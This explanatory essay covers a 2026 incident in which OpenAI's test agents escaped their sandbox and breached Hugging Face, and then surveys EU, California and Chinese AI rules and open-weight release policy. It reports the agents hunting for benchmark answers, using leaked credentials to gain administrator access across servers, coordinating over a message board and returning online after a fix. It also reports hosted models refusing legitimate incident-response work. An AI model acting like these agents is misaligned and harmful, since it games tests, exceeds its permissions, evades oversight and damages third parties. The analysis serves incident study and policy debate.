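OpenAI was measuring how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which its customers use, and the other was a research model it never meant to release. In the test, ExploitGym, agents try to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI (2026) explains that it had reduced the models' refusals and switched off its usual filters to see their full ability, and that the agents had no direct internet connection.

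The agents got out through an internal server that supplied software packages and looked for the answers to the test. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents in several runs inferred that Hugging Face might hold the solutions. They ran commands on 41 production servers by using login credentials that people had left exposed online and flaws in how Hugging Face processes uploaded datasets. In under 13 hours, they went from controlling one server to administrator-level access across several groups of servers. They also downloaded four private code repositories.

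The harm to customers seems to have been small. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes the company's finding that the agents accessed only five customer datasets, all apparently connected to the test or a related one. The agents also read some search query records. Hugging Face found no sign that they had altered the public models that people download. Such changes could have spread the damage much further.

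### Noticing and removing the intruder

Hugging Face uses a language model to sort its security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company discovered the break-in when this system connected several signals. According to SANS's *SEC536*, each of the agents' early probes was too weak to trigger an investigation by itself.

The agents spread through the network over a weekend, and the last action Hugging Face recovered was on Monday afternoon. The company has since changed its alerts so that serious ones reach a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests its weekend response had been slower.

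Staff closed the flaws, removed the agents' access and replaced the stolen credentials. They brought in outside forensic specialists and reported the incident to the police. Lee writes that staff rebuilt about a third of the company's infrastructure from clean copies because they could not distinguish harmless test code left by the agents from real malware.

This got the agents out of Hugging Face's network but did not end their runs, which only OpenAI could do. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the agents turned back to OpenAI's own research systems and, on 19 July, gained administrator-level access to part of its cloud infrastructure.

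### Blocked by the hosted models

Hugging Face also needed to know what the agents had read and which credentials they had copied. The agents had worked from an unprotected application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company. Hugging Face recovered some of their logs from this application while removing the agents. Its investigation covered more than 17,000 recorded events.

Reading all of these by hand was impractical. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face* explains that most of the actions failed and that the successful route was hidden among them. The team therefore had AI agents go through the log, build a timeline, list the stolen credentials and separate real damage from false trails. Hugging Face says this took hours instead of the usual days.

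The team first tried hosted models, but the providers' filters blocked the requests because the log was full of real attack commands. Hugging Face said the filters "cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker". *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Hugging Face's Clem Delangue also complained that a defender can get an account flagged during an incident.

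The team switched to Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which helped here because it often fails to refuse hacking work. The team also used it to decode most of the agents' encrypted commands and data. Because the model ran on Hugging Face's own servers, neither the attack data nor the credentials in it left the company.

Hugging Face did not name the models that refused or say how many requests they blocked, and its business depends on open models. But Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many other defenders were getting high refusal rates from the leading models. *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content* (Helton, 2026) describes Claude Code blocking even a mild request to look for interesting patterns in the settings of Git, a common programming tool.

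Hugging Face advises defenders to choose and vet a capable model they can run themselves before an incident. It adds that this "is not an argument against safety measures on hosted models". David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, went further and said there was no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle. He has a point where a free model does the job equally well, since a refusal then hinders an attacker little. But dropping the filters for everyone would also help attackers wherever the hosted model is better, and defenders who have their own model ready don't need the filters dropped.

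### How OpenAI traced the agents to its own test

OpenAI had several earlier chances to notice the problem. In late May an internal team saw agents leaving messages for one another on the package server and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June an alert led staff to the ExploitGym test, but the people on call advised that the test did not need to stop. A week later the agents overloaded and crashed the package server. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the resulting investigation showed the agents had broken into the server.

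OpenAI rebuilt the server and restarted its tests. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) says the leaders handling the crash did not know about the message board or understand why it mattered. The agents were back on the internet a day after the tests resumed.

| July 2026 | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| 5–7 | | Finds the break-in on its package server, rebuilds it and resumes testing |
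| 8 | | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 | Agents break in and spread; staff detect and remove them | No alert leads staff to the intrusion |
| 16 | Discloses the intrusion without knowing whose agent it was | |
| 17 | | Asks, as a customer, whether its own data is affected |
| 19 | | Investigates a new alert and begins stopping the test |
| 20 | Says it has already replaced two of the credentials OpenAI found | Finds Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and gets in touch |
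| 21 | | Says publicly that its models were responsible |

*Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) highlights an exchange on 20 July in which OpenAI asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials and learned that Hugging Face had already cancelled them because of the intrusion. Hugging Face's evidence also contained the name of an OpenAI server and an outside account that the agents had used for storage. It is unclear whether Hugging Face's staff had recognised the server's name before OpenAI contacted them.

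### What OpenAI's control and records were worth

OpenAI ran the models, the harness and the computers, so it had every power a provider can have. It still failed to prevent the intrusion, and Hugging Face discovered it first.

OpenAI argues that the safeguards it gives customers would have helped. In later tests, its normal ChatGPT harness and instructions cut the models' tendency to attack outside systems more than a hundredfold. It also says that its current system for monitoring models' reasoning would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach. OpenAI made both claims after studying the incident, when it knew what to look for. An alert might not have prevented the breach, since staff had received one on 27 June and let the test continue.

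OpenAI's records were more useful afterwards. Hugging Face could reconstruct the agents' commands, but OpenAI also had the agents' reasoning and test results, which showed that agents stuck on a task had gone looking for the answer. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The records also showed that the agents had used four accounts on four other services during the incident, so OpenAI could warn the companies that ran those services.

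OpenAI could shut down both the test and the research model. By 23 July it had reported that all work with that family of models had stopped, but six days later it found another version still in use. It then moved the weights into restricted storage, which would have achieved little with a model that other people had already downloaded.

Schneier asks why the US government isn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking. Whether or not a charge would succeed, the government has a known company to investigate. If a private operator's agent had used the same Modal application as a base, Hugging Face might have had most of the same timeline without knowing who was responsible.

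### What a small firm or home user would have had

Hugging Face had an automated system to monitor its alerts, staff who worked around the clock, computers that could run a large model, and the money to pay outside specialists. A practitioner commenting on Hugging Face's site thinks that most places running agents lack the logs and forensic effort to reconstruct an attack like this, and would conclude only that "something odd happened in July". That is one person's opinion, but many owners of hacked Exchange servers in 2021 were in much the same position.

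A small firm, even one that had protected its logs, probably couldn't get the kind of evidence Hugging Face got from the agents' outside base. It would have to rely on its own records and whatever the cloud companies involved were willing to share.

The model is a harder problem. In the comments under Hugging Face's disclosure, one reader asked whether a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model would be good enough to analyse such an attack. Another replied that GLM-5.2 can run on four Sparks, small desktop computers that Nvidia sells for AI work. Neither gave test results. A firm could test its chosen model in advance by running a practice attack and checking whether the model finds the stolen passwords in the log. It could also rent a server for a large model when it needs one, but it would then have to send the evidence off-site.

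A home user would probably have to skip the investigation, wipe the computer and change every password from another device. This is sensible, and Hugging Face did something similar with a third of its infrastructure. But the user would not know which files the intruder had copied or whom to warn. They could call their bank, their email company and the police. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face, but an AI company would be unlikely to contact a home user unless the agent used its models and the company had noticed the attack.

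### Fewer restrictions for verified defenders

Providers already had programmes that partly addressed the refusals. OpenAI had launched one for security professionals in February (*Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*, 2026) and begun a limited preview of a model for them in May (*Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber*, 2026). Anthropic had started its own programme in April. OpenAI added Hugging Face to its programme only after the intrusion.

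In August OpenAI expanded Daybreak, its wider programme for defenders. It offered some members GPT-5.6-Cyber, a model designed to refuse less often on certain tasks that both attackers and defenders perform, according to Engadget's *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*. A month later OpenAI was more cautious with a stronger model, GPT-6 Astra. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* reports that Astra was at first limited to defensive tasks such as code review, and that trusted Daybreak users would get more access later.

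Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) describes three levels of access. The lowest covers incident response and malware analysis, the kind of help Hugging Face needed. Individuals with a paid account and a government photo ID can apply for it. Anthropic aims to decide within two days, down from a target of seven business days in early October.

Two days is still too long to wait during an attack like this one, so a firm has to apply beforehand. Many small firms would hire a security company to respond for them. That company needs separate approval to use the programme for clients, which takes about another week. High demand is pushing reviews for the level that covers offensive testing past their two-week target.

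In July Anthropic said it expected to turn down some eligible applicants by mistake, and its current page warns that the filters may block legitimate work even for approved users. Little public evidence shows how often verified responders are blocked during real incidents, so it is hard to judge how well these programmes have worked. Lee advises having a tested model as the fallback rather than relying on an exception process.

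The programmes also do less to protect privacy than to reduce refusals. Anthropic requires most members to let it keep their data so that it can look for misuse. It is developing a way for eligible organisations to store that data in cloud systems they control. Until that is available, a company whose logs contain working passwords still has a good reason to analyse them on its own machines.

### Whether attackers or defenders gain more from an open model

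Attackers can download GLM-5.2 too. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) analyzes what happens when a developer restricts a powerful model and everyone else looks for a substitute. It gives the chance that a group still has no substitute after *t* years as e^(−λt), where λ is the rate at which the group finds one.

In Commey's illustrative example, sophisticated attackers find a substitute for an unpublished model at a rate of 0.95 a year, and defenders at 0.70. After one year, an attacker would have a 39 percent chance of still having no substitute, and a defender 50 percent. Publishing the model at the start would have given it to both, so after a year it would have helped the defender more.

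But opportunistic attackers, who have little money or skill, might hardly ever find a substitute, so they would get almost the full benefit of an open release. Commey therefore concludes that slow access for defenders is not enough to justify publishing a model. Whether publication is justified also depends on how much harm the new attackers do, how many defenders use the model well, and how much it matters that nobody can recall the weights.

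The Hugging Face case supports the part of the argument about defenders. A company with enough hardware used an open model a month after its release to do urgent work that hosted models had refused. The case provides much less evidence about attackers, because OpenAI had switched off the filters for these agents, so they did not need a substitute model or a trick to get past them. A criminal using the public version of GPT-5.6 Sol would have faced filters like those that blocked Hugging Face's team.

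## The EU AI Act and California's SB 1047: duties of developers and operators

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, will require some organisations that run AI systems to monitor them, keep records and report serious incidents, even if the systems run entirely on the organisations' own machines. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would instead have required developers to be able to shut down their largest models.

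### Providers and deployers

The AI Act gives most of its duties to providers and deployers. According to the definitions in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*, a *provider* develops an AI system or a general-purpose model, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, even for free. A provider doesn't have to host the model, so Alibaba can be the legal provider of Qwen3.8-27B although it never sees what people do with their copies. A *deployer* uses an AI system under its own authority, which roughly describes the operator of an agent.

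Under the EU AI Act, people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes have no deployer duties. This exclusion depends only on why someone uses a system, so it applies wherever the model runs and whatever the agent can do. A consultant who uses an agent for clients is a deployer, but someone who uses the same agent only for personal tasks is not, even if it can run any command.

Even the consultant has few duties unless the system is *high-risk*. A system is high-risk if it is a product that must pass an outside safety assessment, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one. It is also generally high-risk if its intended purpose is on a list of sensitive uses, which includes hiring, education and emergency care. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, point out that the intended-purpose test is hard to apply to agents, because an agent that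 can do almost anything has no obvious intended purpose.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) propose treating sensitive uses of a system as intended if its legal provider presents it as useful for almost everything and does not consistently rule those uses out. A disclaimer in the terms of service would not change this if the marketing suggested otherwise.

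This reading could affect OpenClaw, because the Act's general exemption for free and open-source systems does not cover those released as high-risk systems. If the final guidelines keep it, the foundation behind OpenClaw might have to either clearly rule out uses such as triage in all its documents or take on a manufacturer's duties for software it gives away. The guidelines do not bind the courts, so the question may stay open for years.

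### What the operator of a high-risk system must do

The European Commission's *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties. A deployer must follow the system's instructions for use, assign people with the training and authority to oversee it, and monitor how it works. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and tell the legal provider and the national authority. It must report a serious incident immediately, first to the legal provider. It must also keep the automatic logs that it controls for at least six months.

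Article 26 therefore makes the operator responsible for monitoring, part of incident response, and stopping its own system. It does not require the operator to detect abuse across many accounts. Self-hosting makes the logging duty heavier because a clinic that runs both the harness and the model controls all the logs, while a clinic that uses a hosted model controls only some.

Operators can oversee a system only if its design allows it, so the Act also regulates design. Article 14 requires the legal provider of a high-risk system to design it so that the people overseeing it can interrupt it with a stop button or something similar. Summer Yue's email agent was not high-risk, but it would have failed this requirement because her typed orders to stop had no effect.

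These duties will start on 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products. They were due to start in August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment often called the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

Systems already on the market by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, according to Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Whether an agent stays exempt will depend largely on what counts as a significant change. OpenClaw's developers release new versions often, and an owner can replace the model without changing the harness.

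### The exemption for open-weight models

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them with fines since August 2026. A model's legal provider must normally prepare technical documentation for the authorities and for companies that build on the model. Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces an exemption from both duties for models under a free and open-source licence, if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

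The exemption ends when a model poses *systemic risk*. The Act presumes this risk if training the model took more than 10^25 computing operations, and the Commission can also designate a model based on its abilities. The legal provider must then notify the Commission, test the model against attacks, reduce any serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

A common rule of thumb estimates training computation as six operations for each parameter and each token of training text. For a model like Qwen3.8-Max, which uses only some of its parameters at a time, the relevant number is the parameters used for each token, or about 96 billion. Alibaba trained its earlier Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion tokens. If it used the same amount for the two newer models, the totals would be:

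- Qwen3.8-27B: 6 × 27 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 5.8 × 10^24, below the threshold
- Qwen3.8-Max: 6 × 96 billion × 36 trillion ≈ 2.1 × 10^25, above it

The true figures could be higher, since Alibaba may have used more text, and training on agent tasks adds to the total. But the example shows how a capable model that fits on a laptop could keep the exemption while a larger model in the same family lost it.

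Some of the systemic-risk duties make little sense once the weights are public. A developer cannot protect a file from theft after giving it away, and it can report incidents on other people's machines only if it hears about them. Testing before release matters much more. Under the Act's voluntary code of practice, developers should assess four risks in particular, including help with cyberattacks and loss of control, and test models with tools attached, as an agent would use them. They should not release a model if the risk is unacceptable. Gardhouse and colleagues caution that a developer cannot foresee every risk that arises when someone else connects the model to particular tools and data.

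One new rule takes the type of release into account. Since 2 December 2026 the Act has banned AI systems that make sexual images of children, or of identifiable people without their consent. The ban covers systems built to make such images and systems that foreseeably make them and lack reasonable safeguards. The amendment's explanatory text suggests refusal training and filtered training data. For companies that keep control of a system, it also suggests ways to track and report misuse. If people get round the safeguards, the developer must take corrective measures that are reasonable given how it released the system, and the text gives open-source release as an example.

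### A hobbyist, a clinic and a firm that retrains a model

A hobbyist who runs a local agent to sort personal email has no deployer duties under the Act. The same is probably true of MJ Rathbun's operator, if the "social experiment" was a private project. Other laws, including criminal and defamation law, still apply to both.

A clinic's duties depend on what its agent does. According to Osborne Clarke's *Life Sciences and Healthcare*, the Commission's draft guidelines classify systems that rank emergency patients as high-risk, but not tools that manage appointments. RAPS's *EU Commission drafts guidelines on classifying high risk systems* adds that a triage system may also be a medical device. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* gives August 2028 as the date when duties start for AI in such devices. A clinic whose system fits both categories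 would be wise to prepare for the earlier of the two dates, December 2027.

The clinic's duties also depend on how it got the agent. If it buys a finished triage product and runs it on its own server, it is a deployer. It must have a trained staff member who can overrule the agent and a way to stop the agent, and it must keep six months of logs. If it provides public services, it must also assess the effects on patients' fundamental rights before first use.

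Suppose the clinic instead downloads OpenClaw and Qwen3.8-27B and writes its own triage instructions. Under Article 25, reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, someone who gives an existing system a new high-risk purpose becomes its legal provider. The clinic would then need a quality management system, a formal assessment that the agent meets the Act's requirements and, where required, an entry in an EU register. Few clinics could do this, so the Act will probably lead them to use finished products.

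Article 25 gives the clinic some help by requiring a system's original provider to share documentation and known weaknesses with the new provider, unless the original provider has clearly ruled out high-risk uses. Suppliers of parts must also agree in writing what help they will give. The Act exempts free tools from this second duty but not general-purpose models, so Alibaba would apparently owe the clinic a written agreement. It is hard to see how this would work when the clinic only downloaded a file.

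A firm that retrains an open-weight model could legally count as the provider of a model, of a system, or of neither. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that a firm becomes the provider of a modified model only if the retraining uses more than a third of the computation that went into the original. Most firms will never use nearly that much. A firm that does has to document only its changes and the new training data.

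People who remove a model's refusals won't reach the limit either. At a typical speed of 4 × 10^14 operations a second, the 2,200 processor hours Anthropic used on GLM-5.3 come to about 3 × 10^21 operations. A third of the estimated total for Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model, would be around 600 times as much. The limit spares small firms a lot of paperwork, but it measures how much computation someone has put into a model, not how dangerous the result is.

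A small amount of retraining can still create system-level duties. If the firm trains a model on its old personnel files and uses it to rank job applicants, it has a high-risk system, however little computing power the training used.

| Person or organisation | Role under the Act | Main duties | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobbyist with a private email agent | No deployer duties | None | – |
| Clinic that buys a triage agent | Deployer | Human oversight, monitoring, incident reports, logs | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for some medical devices |
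| Clinic that builds its own triage agent | Legal provider and deployer | The same, plus safety assessment, documentation and quality management | The same dates |
| Firm that retrains a model to rank job applicants | Legal provider and deployer | The same as for the clinic that builds its own | 2 December 2027 |
| Firm that publishes a model after retraining above the one-third limit | Legal provider of the modified model | Document the changes and new training data | Already in force |

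National authorities will supervise most deployers, but they can only check systems they know about. They will probably learn of a public hospital's triage agent through a register or a complaint, but they may never learn of an agent that a manager has set up on an office laptop to rank job applicants.

### SB 1047's shutdown duty

SB 1047 focused on developers. It covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million to train, and some expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, the developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown".

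The bill defined a full shutdown as stopping training and shutting down "a covered model controlled by a developer" and any modified versions the developer controlled. A company could have complied by being able to switch off its own servers. The duty did not apply to copies of the weights that others had downloaded, because the developer did not control those copies.

Senator Scott Wiener, SB 1047's author, deliberately limited the bill's shutdown duty after open-source developers objected that they could not stop copies on other people's computers. A duty to stop every copy would in practice have banned open releases of the largest models, since users could remove any remote switch from the software. The state could not easily have stopped those copies either. The FBI did remove web shells from private Exchange servers, but that depended on hackers having damaged the machines.

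SB 1047 would have barred developers from releasing a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it, or a modified version, would cause or enable a critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack. Companies that rent out computing power would have had to verify the identity of any customer who rented enough to train a covered model, and be able to shut down the machines that customer was using. These rental rules would have applied to a very large private project on rented hardware, but not to an agent on a laptop or a single rented server.

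Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He argued that its focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting, which the EU's high-risk category is meant to cover. Two years later, Newsom's point about size looks stronger, because by the estimates above, both Qwen3.8 models would fall below the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations.

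### What SB 53 requires instead

A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It keeps the 10^26 threshold but drops the shutdown duty. Developers must publish a report on each new model they release, including its intended uses and any restrictions. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. Publishing weights counts as a release, so the law covers open models too.

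Developers must report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them, or alert an authority within 24 hours if someone's life is in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. Companies face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

The reporting rule works best for hosted models, because the developer has records that can reveal an incident. The developer of an open-weight model may learn of one from the news. SB 53 partly makes up for this by requiring the Office of Emergency Services to accept reports from the public. The victim of a private agent could therefore report an incident, but would first have to work out which model was involved. The operator has no duties under SB 53.

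### Public services and private use in China

China also regulates the company that offers a service more than the person who runs a model. According to Commey, the country's 2023 Interim Measures on generative AI require companies that offer AI to the public to handle harmful content, protect data and respond to incidents. Companies whose services could influence public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms.

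The measures do not cover research or a company's internal use. They therefore exclude a Chinese firm that runs GLM-5.3 for its own staff and a person who uses a local agent without offering it to anyone else, though China's general laws on data and cybersecurity still apply. The measures also do not give the government any power to recall weights that people abroad have downloaded.

### The American dispute over open weights in 2026

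In the summer of 2026, Axios reported that US officials had considered measures that could restrict American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. More than 230 companies and organisations then signed a letter defending open weights. Critics accused Anthropic of wanting a ban, which its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied in a public statement. Amodei called open-weight models without dangerous abilities a public good and supported mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

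Dries Buytaert, founder of the free website-building software Drupal, describes these events in *Responsibility follows control* (dri.es). He favours open weights and thinks the two camps disagree less about whether they carry risks than about when those risks justify stopping a release.

In November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese AI models because the models are cheap, work well and are easy to customise (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models as an alternative.

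The chairs' proposal is narrower than a ban and easier to enforce, since the government decides whom it hires and can write conditions into contracts. It would protect federal systems from a hidden fault like the one Cohere suspected in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, but it would not stop criminals from using the same models. An American open model could also be just as useful to them.

The US government also has reasons to want models that no company can switch off. A June 2026 memorandum on AI in national security, which Commey summarises, lets agencies adapt open-source systems when ordinary commercial access would not suit a mission. It also requires them to make sure that no vendor can unilaterally disable or substantially change a system. A private company that chooses open weights after seeing Claude Fable 5 go offline has much the same concern.

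### Buytaert's argument that responsibility should follow control

Buytaert thinks the debate treats a model's release as the only decision that matters. With open weights, several groups make decisions that can prevent harm, and he would hold each responsible for its own. Developers control training, testing and release. Sites such as Hugging Face control what they tell people about a file's origin and how they check it. Whoever builds the agent decides what it can reach, which actions need approval and what it records. Users are responsible for deliberate misuse.

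He compares this with road safety. Carmakers certify that their cars meet government standards, drivers need a licence, and in many states a bar may be liable if it serves a drunk customer who then causes a crash. He also draws on Drupal, which has to handle reports of security flaws responsibly but is not to blame when someone builds a fraudulent website with it.

Buytaert would block a release only if there is clear evidence that the model makes catastrophic harm, such as mass deaths, much easier than existing tools do, and that blocking it would substantially reduce the danger rather than just move it to another country. He accepts that publication may be the last moment when anyone has meaningful control. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence of an open model that dangerous, but he expected one eventually. GLM-5.3 came out a month later with much stronger hacking abilities, though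 fraud and ordinary break-ins would not meet his definition of catastrophe.

His principle fits careless but honest operators well. A firm that lets an agent delete records without approval made that choice and can answer for it. The principle works less well for someone nobody can find, like MJ Rathbun's operator. Even an operator the police can find may be unable to pay for the damage.

The second part of Buytaert's test raises another problem when several countries can each build a dangerous model. Each can argue that blocking its own release would achieve little because another country will publish one. All of them might then publish, although everyone would have been safer if none had. Buytaert could reply that a ban in one country would not solve this either and would mostly strengthen the largest companies.

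### Estimating whom a restriction delays

Commey's mathematical model of how soon attackers and defenders find substitutes also compares four policies: keeping an AI model on the developer's servers, giving it to selected defenders before publishing it, publishing it with safeguards, and publishing it with minimal restrictions. For each policy, it adds up the benefits over time and subtracts the expected harm, discounting later years. It also subtracts a one-time penalty for publishing weights that can't be withdrawn.

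Commey assumes that skilled attackers can remove safeguards. Safeguards still deter some opportunistic attackers, but they also get in the way of defenders.

An early release to defenders helps only if they get their protection working before attackers find a substitute and before the model becomes public. If defenders finish at a rate of μ a year, attackers find substitutes at a rate of λ, and the head start lasts τ years, the chance of success is

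μ / (μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

Commey's example uses μ = 2.5 and λ = 0.95. At those rates, a two-week head start like the one before GLM-5.3's release would succeed about 9 percent of the time, and a 1.72-year head start about 72 percent. A longer head start would barely increase the success rate, because some attackers will always find a substitute first.

With the example's other values, a head start of 1.72 years followed by publication with safeguards is best, slightly ahead of immediate publication with safeguards. Keeping the model on the developer's servers comes third, and minimal restrictions last. Commey also tried 2,048 combinations of values. Immediate publication with safeguards was best in 44 percent of them, the head start in 31 percent, developer hosting in 18 percent and minimal restrictions in 7 percent.

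These percentages depend on which values Commey chose to try, so they are not probabilities. Hosting was best in 32 percent of cases with a wider range of values and in 8 percent with a narrower one. Hosting does best when many opportunistic attackers would use an open model and skilled attackers are slow to find a substitute. Publication does best when many independent defenders would make good use of the model.

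The model relies on several simplifying assumptions. Each group's chance of finding a substitute stays the same from month to month, although in reality one major release could give everybody a substitute on the same day. A substitute is either good enough or useless. Attackers and defenders search independently, and the developer keeps to its announced policy. The user supplies the size of the worst possible disaster, so people who disagree about that size cannot use the model to settle their disagreement.

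Commey acknowledges that nobody has measured the most important quantities, including how long skilled attackers take to find a substitute, how quickly defenders turn access into working protection, and how many people attack only because a model is free to download. Developers and governments could start to collect some of this data at each release, for example by recording how long their chosen defenders take to install fixes. The third quantity would be much harder to measure, because these attackers run the model on their own machines.
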